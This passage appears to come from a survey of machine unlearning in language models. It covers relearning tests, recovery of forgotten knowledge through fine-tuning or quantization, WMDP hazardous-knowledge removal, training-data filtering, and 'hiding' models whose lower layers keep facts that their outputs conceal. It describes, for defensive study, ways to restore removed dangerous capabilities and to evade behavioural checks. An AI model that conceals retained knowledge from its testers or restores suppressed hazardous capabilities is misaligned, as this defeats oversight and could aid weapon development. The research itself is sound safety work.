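Hidden knowledge eventually disappears. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on text from an artificial grammar, then on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps.

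The two losses also respond differently to the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each update. If every update moves a parameter in the same direction, t updates move it a distance of about ηt. If the directions are random, many updates cancel out and the distance is about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η<sup>2</sup> in the second. Luo and colleagues found that the change in output followed the first pattern and the loss of internal representations followed the second. With the learning rate cut to a third, the model would take three times as many steps to stop using a rule and nine times as many to lose its representation of it.

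They found the same gap in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. In this experiment, at least, the speed of relearning reflected how intact those representations were. In larger models trained to write code, the researchers saw a similar gap only in some cases.

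Most unlearning runs are short and use small learning rates, so many probably end after the output has changed but before the representations have.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A simple relearning test is flawed when the target is a fact, because training any model on "Ana Velde was born in Tartu" will teach it to answer "Tartu", even if it never had the information.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids reteaching the facts it tests by splitting the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V. Deeb and Roger retrain the model on T and ask it only about V. The facts must be independent, so that learning those in T does not help the model guess those in V. Suppose 200 unrelated novelists had asked a developer to remove their birthplaces. The tester could retrain the model on 160 of the birthplaces and ask about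 the other 40. If the model can now answer about those 40, it must already have held the answers, and retraining only made them accessible.

The standard behind this test is stricter than a change in the model's answers. If θ is the trained parameters, U the unlearning procedure and Y the correct answer, unlearning has removed the information when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. If Ana had been born in Narva and the model had learned that instead, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. Deeb and Roger apply this only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

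They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including gradient difference and RMU. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, answers to exam questions in several subjects, and potentially hazardous knowledge. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for questions. The unlearning data was ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They measured

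Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, among runs that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, much of the information about years was still recoverable.

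The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that retained nothing would still get about 25% right. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned model scored 66% after further training, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 82% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still a large share.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model shortly before unlearning. A model that had never been taught the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, which confirms that the facts in T provide little information about those in V. The recovery rate for the taught birthdays was below 35% after gradient difference or training on random wrong answers, and was high only after RMU. Facts added in a last round of training seem easier to remove than those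 from a model's original training, so benchmarks that add invented people this way, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on Ana Velde's birthplace.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other suppressed birthdays restored it to 83%.

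A low recovery rate does not prove removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on 160 novelists might not bring back the facts about the other 40. The test also needs many independent facts, so it cannot check a single deletion like Ana's. A developer could, however, try the same deletion method on a few hundred similar facts and judge the method by the result.

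### Recovery from unrelated text

The retraining data need not come from the forget set. Palit and colleagues mention experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. With language models, researchers had mostly attributed such recovery to subject matter shared by the retraining data and the forgotten text, and the BLUR benchmark supported this explanation. On that view, a model that has forgotten passages of *Harry Potter* is most likely to recover them when trained on other text about Harry.

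*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with that evidence. BLUR trained models for one pass through sets of text that differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of updates and took the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the *Harry Potter* test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry.

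That comparison measured word overlap, so the filler result is hard to interpret. If unlearning has left a model writing gibberish, any training that gets it writing sentences again could raise its overlap with the old answers.

Their main experiment was stricter and counted an answer as recovered only if it contained an author's exact full name. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then retrained copies of it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other asked for the full names of different authors.

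The second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none, while a few updates on the second brought them back. This is surprising because the second set contained nothing about the forgotten authors, whereas the first named them repeatedly and gave some of their birthplaces, so it contained most of what the model needed to answer.

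Yoon and colleagues measured how alike two sentences are in form by

Similarity = 1 − d ÷ (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the edit distance between the two, counted in characters instead of tokens. The second set averaged 0.45 against the questions about the forgotten names, and the first 0.23. The likely explanation is that the forgotten questions and answers nearly all followed the same pattern, such as "The full name of the author is …". Gradient ascent suppressed this wording more than the names themselves. Retraining on the same pattern restored the wording, and the names came back with it.

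In Ana Velde's case, this suggests that training on a harmless list of sentences like "Jaan Kask was born in Pärnu" could do more to bring back "Tartu" than training on reviews of her novels. A company that lets customers train its model on their own data would struggle to screen out such a list, because it mentions neither Ana nor Tartu.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This lowered the similarity score to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, retraining on the other authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its ability to answer other questions, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

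### Recovery by rounding

A user can sometimes restore forgotten text without training. People who run models on small computers often store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, a process called quantization. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had unlearned news articles or the *Harry Potter* books. When the unlearning method also protected general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization, and 83% after quantization to four bits per parameter.

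The simplest form of rounding is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ),  Δ = (largest |w| in the group) ÷ 2<sup>N−1</sup>

where w is a parameter and N the number of bits. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.8 and N is 4, then Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.23 to 0.21. Both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. With eight bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning usually changes parameters so little that the rounded model closely resembles the rounded original.

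*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows why this cannot be the full explanation. If unlearning moved every parameter by 0.02 and the rounding step Δ were 0.1, about one parameter in five would cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1. The average change would still be 0.02, so small changes spread over many parameters should normally survive rounding.

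They trace much of the problem to the unlearning software. Several widely used programs store parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.3 are about 0.002 apart. If an update adds 0.00001 to a parameter of 0.3, the result rounds back to 0.3, however many times the update is repeated. In the programs behind two popular benchmarks, between 83% and 95% of parameters never changed. The changes were concentrated in parameters very close to zero, where the format is more precise, and some kinds of four-bit rounding erase exactly those changes.

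To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounded each update. Their version rounds up or down at random, with the odds set so that the result is right on average. In the example above, the parameter would move up by 0.002 about once in 200 updates. After four-bit compression, a model that had unlearned news articles had a verbatim score of 30.2 when its updates were rounded the usual way and 0.09 when they were rounded at random.

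By then, the second model had gone too far in the other direction, and the tampering was easy to detect with a membership inference attack. Yuan and Yuan therefore repeated the comparison at earlier stopping points. Compression raised the verbatim score by 24.9 points with the usual rounding and by 2.1 with random rounding. A cruder kind of compression still restored some text in both cases, so the fix is incomplete.

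Compression also affected recitation much more than answers. The model with the usual rounding had a knowledge score of 49.4 before compression and 48.4 after. Asking it questions about the articles before compression would have shown that it still had most of what it needed to answer them.

Rounding the parameters adds no information about the forget set, so if a long, distinctive passage comes back word for word, the unlearned parameters must have contained it. Recovering nothing is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a developer can make changes large enough to survive rounding that still let further training recover the information.

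### Two models with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether an unlearned model whose outputs almost perfectly matched those of a never-taught model would, with further training, also learn the information as slowly as the never-taught model.

They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a never-taught model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the never-taught one on text in both languages. This kind of training, in which a student model copies a teacher's output probabilities, is called distillation. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

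KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

where P(y) is the teacher's probability for token y, Q(y) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and in this experiment it fell close to zero. The researchers trained a second student in the same way, but started it from random parameters.

Both students now responded to Korean much as a model that had never seen it would. The researchers then trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that started as the bilingual model learned it far faster than the never-taught model, while the student that started from random parameters learned it about as fast as the never-taught model. The same pattern appeared in models that were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

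The bilingual model had twice as much training as the never-taught one, so it might have relearned faster simply because it had trained more. A fairer control would have trained on a third language for those billion tokens, as Plantinga and colleagues' control did. The arithmetic experiment largely avoids this problem, because its never-taught model trained for the same number of steps, with English text in place of multiplication and division.

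These results show that models with similar outputs can still differ in what they contain, so a tester who compared only the outputs would have passed both students. But the results concern a language and a set of arithmetic skills, and a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, might leave a much smaller trace.

Lee and colleagues turned the finding into an unlearning method. They applied a standard method such as gradient difference or RMU, then distilled the result into a new network with random parameters. The new network relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did. To save computation, they also tried starting the student partway between the unlearned model and random noise:

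starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × noise

Here α, which is unrelated to the α for keys, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method produced models that resisted relearning about as well as models retrained on filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also made a 2-billion-parameter Google model more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge, but that model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average.

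### What fast relearning can prove

Even with a never-taught model for comparison, the result depends on how much training the tester allows. Suppose a tester trains an unlearned model and a never-taught one on the birthplaces of 40 novelists, with these invented results:

| Training steps | Unlearned model: correct | Never-taught model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 15% |
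| 20 | 90% | 50% |
| 60 | 98% | 90% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

The two models look identical before any training and again after 200 steps, but after five steps the unlearned model is 45 percentage points ahead. It also reaches 90% in one-third as many steps as the other model. The conclusion could depend on which of these figures a report gives, so testers should publish the whole curve for both models.

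Testing a single fact gives too coarse a measurement. A large model may learn Ana Velde's birthplace in four steps if it has never been trained on that fact and in three if it has, and a one-step difference could easily be chance.

The learning rate also affects the result. If it suits the unlearned model better than the never-taught one, the tester may see a saving unrelated to memory. If it is too low for both, hidden knowledge may not reappear in the time allowed. Lee and colleagues tried several rates and used the most successful attack at each step.

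Slow relearning is weak evidence of forgetting, because some methods are designed to make further training difficult. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger tried many more learning rates and training lengths than usual on a RepNoise model, and recovered as much accuracy as they got from training the original model. Lee and colleagues found that methods built to resist relearning resisted it noticeably less well after 500 training steps than after 40.

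How much further training a test should allow depends on who might do the training. A developer worried about a well-funded group that wants a dangerous skill should allow a lot, since such a group could collect its own training data. But a stranger who trains the model on Ana Velde's birthplace must already know it, so she has more reason to worry about someone who trains the model on other people's birthplaces, or just compresses it to fit on a laptop, and then asks for hers.

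## Removing a capability

To remove a fact about Ana Velde, a developer can look for the pages that state it, and a tester can then ask a question that has a definite answer. A capability, such as writing competently about Estonian novelists, can't be traced to a list of pages or tested by looking for a single correct answer. It draws on thousands of reviews, histories of Estonia, and everything the model has learned about describing a plot or comparing two writers, so deleting every page about Velde would hardly affect it.

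Bogen and colleagues explain that this makes removal difficult because a developer can delete a document before training, but can't delete a pattern that the model would learn from many documents, most of them harmless. They give the example of a school chemistry course, from which someone could in principle work out the formulas of some toxic molecules. To rule that out, a developer would have to remove the whole course, and the model would lose a great deal of ordinary chemistry.

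A model can also make up for missing material with general skill. If it can review Finnish novels, it can probably write a passable review of an Estonian one when a user pastes in a few chapters. Testers therefore measure a capability by giving the model many tasks and comparing its score with that of a model that lacks the skill. The result is a matter of degree and depends on which tasks the testers chose.

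### Training a skill away

One way to try to remove a skill is to train the model to fail at it. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tested whether a model that has learned to fail on some examples of a task will also fail on new ones. They reduced each question in 21 sets to a choice between two answers. They first trained Llama 2 7B on the correct answers, then on the same questions with an answer picked at random each time.

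They measured the result on questions the model had not trained on, in two ways:

Forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − 50%

Forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 50%)

Suppose guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The gap between its new accuracy and guessing is 10 percentage points. The ratio of the accuracy it lost to its original lead over guessing is 30/40, or 0.75. A gap of 0 and a ratio of 1 mean that the model now does no better than guessing.

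The model learned to answer the training questions almost at random. On new questions, the results varied enormously:

| Task | Accuracy on new questions after forgetting |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 50% |
| Harder school science questions (ARC Challenge) | 50% |
| Everyday physical common sense (PIQA) | 69% |
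| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 76% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 79% |
| Easier school science questions (ARC Easy) | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models tend to keep common sense and scientific knowledge but lose grammar and the ability to judge what follows from a sentence, though the table shows exceptions to both patterns. Difficulty doesn't explain the results, since the model forgot how to answer the harder science questions but not the easier ones. Forgetting spread further on tasks where the model had been less confident and where its hidden states varied less between questions, but both links were weak.

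They also report that using 100 training examples instead of 1,000 made little difference. That holds for many tasks, but on a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy after forgetting was 77% with 100 examples and 50% with 1,000.

Surprisingly, many tasks were easier to damage by training the model on random answers to a different task than on random answers to their own questions. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well but began to guess when asked whether one sentence followed from another. A developer who used this method to remove scientific ability would have damaged a different ability instead. The random answers had probably weakened how the model chose between options, which mattered most on tasks where its preferences were already weak.

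The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's hidden states to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes were about as accurate after forgetting as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become no better than guessing. The training had therefore removed little of the information a probe can use, though this does not prove that the model could still do the tasks.

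### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Most work on removing capabilities concerns knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

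The questions are a proxy because publishing dangerous ones would help the people the benchmark is meant to stop. Experts wrote questions about neighbouring topics and earlier steps, and removed any that seemed sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private test. A model had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy works.

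Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. RMU scrambles a model's activations on text from the forget set, which did not include the benchmark questions. For biosecurity, the forget set consisted of research papers. The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | All of MMLU | MMLU virology |
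|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

Three older methods did worse than RMU on Zephyr. The best of them lowered the model's biosecurity accuracy to 43.8% and its MMLU score by seven points, compared with one point for RMU.

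The average over 57 subjects does not show most of RMU's damage. Two of the three models fell to about chance on introductory virology, which nurses and biology students need, and all three lost between 20 and 38 points on computer security. Scores on college biology fell by no more than five points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removed too much. They did not try to remove the chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss. For subjects that defenders also need, they suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists.

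### What a score near chance leaves open

The scores after RMU are slightly above chance. Guessing on all 1,273 questions would nearly always produce a score between about 22.6% and 27.4%, so even Yi's 30.7% on biosecurity suggests that a little of the knowledge survived.

Chance is also too low a baseline. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right, so a model that had never read any virology but had learned how people write exam questions could score well above 25%. RMU pushed all three models below 46%, which suggests that it disrupted how they handle questions on these subjects as well as what they could recall.

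O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test to deal with the problem. In the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, they used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, so it could not compare lengths or rule out the odd one.

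A model can score low without having lost the knowledge being tested. Li and colleagues' software records whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model gives the highest probability. A model that has become confused by the subject may give the same letter the highest probability every time. If the correct letters are evenly spread, it will score 25% even if it retains the knowledge. A model trained to decline such questions may also score 25%, because the software records a letter even when the model would have written a refusal.

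A model could also fail the exam and still help someone with a dangerous project. Bogen and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions do not test what happens when a user supplies part of the missing information and asks the model to reason about it. A user who already has most of what they need may want help with only one ordinary step, which no list of hazardous questions would cover. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to use its knowledge.

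Li and colleagues also tested RMU with linear probes. Probes trained on half the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half, at every layer. They then ran a program that searches for a string of tokens that will make a model answer a forbidden question. It succeeded on the original Yi model in under 50 steps and had still failed on the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tried only one question from each subject.

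The third check gave the opposite result. When they trained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They had changed only three layers, and they concede that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Deeb and Roger's results in the previous section point to the same conclusion. Probes found little after RMU, but the ability was still easy to restore, which is almost the reverse of what happened after training on random answers.

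### Never learning it in the first place

A developer who plans ahead can keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data with text on WMDP's biosecurity topics filtered out.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on those topics. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them. In the second, a small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier stage took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

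For the strictest version, the researchers removed every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which used more scientific text. In the weaker version, they applied the classifier only in the final part, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

The filtered models scored at chance when the options were not shown together. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking after training. Circuit breaking, which resembles RMU, trains a model so that its activations on unwanted text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The multiple-choice scores alone would have made circuit breaking look like the better way to remove the knowledge.

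Further training reversed that ranking. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this far better than the others, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. They then trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons instead. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, because it had only suppressed what the models knew, and training on other subjects can bring that back. The filtered models' scores did not change, because those models had never learned the material.

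The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading. They also tested high-school and college biology to check that filtering had spared it. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both sets of exam questions because those subjects overlap with the filtered topics, so the results don't show how much harmless knowledge of viruses the models lost. The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biosecurity questions, and a stronger model might work out more from the data the filter left in.

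Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is the "ununlearning" that Shumailov and colleagues described. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

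How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model finds the information with a search tool, the user could have searched for it too, so the model adds less. A company could also make use of this weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and letting its model consult it only for users the company trusts.

The researchers also trained models on deliberately false text about the forbidden topics, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. But training filtered models on this text often raised their test scores instead. The false text can't have taught them the right answers, so the researchers suspect it made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the test.

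Filtering training data may also work for only some capabilities. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude, or to agree to a harmful request, from almost any text because neither takes precise knowledge, while detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a developer can find and remove. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results so far.

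### Filtering words, and confining knowledge to part of a network

Removing whole documents is crude, because a page about hospital budgets may contain two sentences on treating pneumonia. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They think such fragments matter because GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted on those pages.

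Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

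They measured the effect by how much less computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, filtering tokens gave a factor of 7,000, while filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

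The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the filtered model learned during training, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately and found that filtering was about ten times as resistant to further training as a leading unlearning method.

Their results also show that models that score at chance on an exam can still differ in capability. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams. But when the researchers asked them ordinary health questions and had another model grade the replies, the model trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered one. Filtering documents reduced correct answers by less.

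Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. Flagging fewer documents would let more dangerous text through, and a large model may learn a lot from a few missed documents.

Shilov and colleagues therefore tried to confine the knowledge to one part of the network by reserving some of the neurons and attention heads in every layer before training. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts. When the model trained on text labelled as safe, they switched off the reserved parts, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with no clear label could change any part of the network. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

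Biology text that the labels missed still tends to change mostly the reserved parts, because those parts already handle the subject. In a small test with English and Spanish stories, the method kept working when much of the Spanish was unlabelled, while ordinary filtering quickly got worse. The method used 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

For the main test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then trained it on biology again and counted how many tokens of this training it needed before it could predict biology text as well as a model trained on all the data. The strict filter in the table also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

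| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Confining biology to reserved parts | 92 million |

The strictly filtered model is the closest one here to a model that was never taught the material. The network with confined knowledge took just as long to recover the capability, even though it had trained on the biology articles, and it kept more of the neighbouring sciences. After RMU, the model needed only 14% as much text to recover it. These results come from experiments on one very small model, and a lead of a few million tokens over the weaker filter could be due to chance.

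Large developers now filter their training data too. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all mentioned removing harmful content before training, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a commercial model that fails a question about viruses never learned the answer or has learned to withhold it.

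### How hard restoration should be

On one view, a capability is gone only if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. In the previous section's terms, the savings should be close to zero. If a model trained on strictly filtered data stands in for the never-taught model, Shilov and colleagues' figures give savings of 86% for RMU and none for the reserved parts.

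The main argument for this view is that nobody can test every way of bringing a hidden ability back. Circuit breaking, for example, looked sound until someone trained the model on Wikipedia. If the ability isn't there, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every one. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that surviving many different kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour.

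The rival view is that a developer only has to make restoration too difficult for the people who are likely to attempt it. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their parameters private. Users can train these companies' models only through the company's service, and the company can reapply RMU afterwards. Further training undoes RMU, which on this view is a serious flaw if anyone can download the model but a minor one if the model stays on the company's computers. Bogen and colleagues take a similar view of the law. They expect technical methods to remain imperfect, and suggest that regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts instead of demanding perfect results.

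For models that people can download, the second view depends on estimates that may not stay accurate. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many individuals could afford to rent. They accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could run several thousand for little extra money. They expect the main obstacle to be the shortage of good training text, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. But only one person has to pay that cost, because once someone has restored the ability and posted the new parameters online, everyone else can download them.

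The first view also has a gap, because a model can meet its standard and still be dangerous. In one invented case, training a never-taught model in some harmful skill would cost $2,000, and so would retraining an unlearned model. The skill is completely gone, but almost anyone could afford to put it back. In a second invented case, the training would cost $10 million for the never-taught model and $1 million for the unlearned one. The unlearned model has kept most of what it needs for the skill, but few people could afford to restore the rest.

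Filtering shows the problem most clearly, because a perfectly filtered model is the never-taught model and so meets the first standard automatically. The remaining question is whether teaching it the capability would take enough training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training data, and did not find out how many more it would take. That number will probably fall as models get better at learning from small amounts of text.

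The two views therefore address different questions, and a developer who plans to release a model for download needs a good answer to both. If restoring the ability takes much less effort than teaching it to a filtered model, the model still partly has the ability, which may return by a route nobody tried. If teaching the filtered model also takes little effort, removing the ability gives little protection. A company that keeps its model private can rely more on the second view, as long as nobody steals the parameters.

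## Checking the tests on models whose knowledge is known

The tests in the previous sections can disagree about the same model, and there is usually no way to tell which is right. If a linear probe finds no trace of "Tartu" but a little further training brings it back, a tester would need to know independently whether the information was still there, and nobody knows that for a real model. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that researchers normally check machine-learning results on held-out examples, but unlearning has no natural equivalent. The forget set is the data the developer wants to remove, and closely similar data usually isn't available.

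Researchers can check a test of forgetting by building models whose knowledge is known. They can teach one model some invented facts, train another without them, and see whether the test can tell the two apart. A harder check adds a third model that holds the facts but doesn't give them when asked.

### Taught, never-taught and hiding models

Kaleem ran this kind of check in November 2026 with 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities, such as Paris, Oslo or Cairo. The study used two small language models, GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters and Qwen3-0.6B-Base with 596 million. From each of them, Kaleem made three kinds of comparison model:

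- The taught model learned the birth cities of 108 people and could name nearly all of them.
- The never-taught model had the same training without 48 of those people. It named their cities correctly 2% to 6% of the time, while random guessing would give about 8%.
- The hiding model started as the taught model. Kaleem then used NPO to make it forget the 48 people, but changed only the upper layers. The lower layers stayed identical to the taught model's, so they still held whatever they had held before.

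No model learned anything about the remaining 48 people, who served as controls.

Kaleem also tried to make the taught models forget the same 48 people with ordinary NPO, gradient difference and RMU. Stronger unlearning does more damage, so Kaleem compared only models that met three conditions. They had to name at most 15% of the forgotten cities and keep at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on the other people. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could be at most 20% above the taught model's. Gradient difference never met all three conditions, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, Kaleem had to relax the perplexity limit to 35% to include all three NPO runs.

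Each test gave each of the 48 people a score. Kaleem then calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a random person scores higher in the model under test than in the never-taught model. An AUC of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two models, and a value near 0 or 1 means it nearly always can.

The hiding models passed every behavioural test. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.55 when Kaleem asked about the birth cities in the original wording, and between 0.51 and 0.58 with paraphrases. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that these models had forgotten the cities. The other tests did better:

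| Test | Hiding models | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the final layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning half of the people, tested on the other half | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

All four could distinguish a hiding model from a never-taught one, although relearning did so less reliably than the probe or the logit lens.

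Tests on the known models also indicate that the distance activations move is a poor guide to what information they have lost. An earlier, unpublished version of the study had counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if their activations moved at least 1.5 times as far as those of the controls. Kaleem tried this rule on LEACE, a method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. On GPT-2, LEACE failed at every layer. On Qwen3, a hiding model passed even though its first 27 of 28 layers had not changed at all.

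A taught model can reveal mistakes in the testing software too. In the earlier version, a fault in how the software numbered word positions made the taught GPT-2 model appear to know only 38% of the cities it was later meant to forget. After Kaleem fixed the fault, the figure was 100%. Someone who had tested only an unlearned model with the faulty software could easily have mistaken the error for forgetting.

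### When probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem concludes that the probes and the relearning test give opposite results for the same NPO models. On a scale where the never-taught model is 0 and the taught model is 1, the NPO models score between 0.01 and 0.11 on a probe three-quarters of the way through Qwen3, which suggests that their knowledge of the cities is gone. They score between 0.70 and 0.84 on relearning, which suggests that much of what they need is still there. Kaleem tentatively suggests that NPO removes the pattern a linear probe can read but leaves the parameters close to where they were when the model knew the cities.

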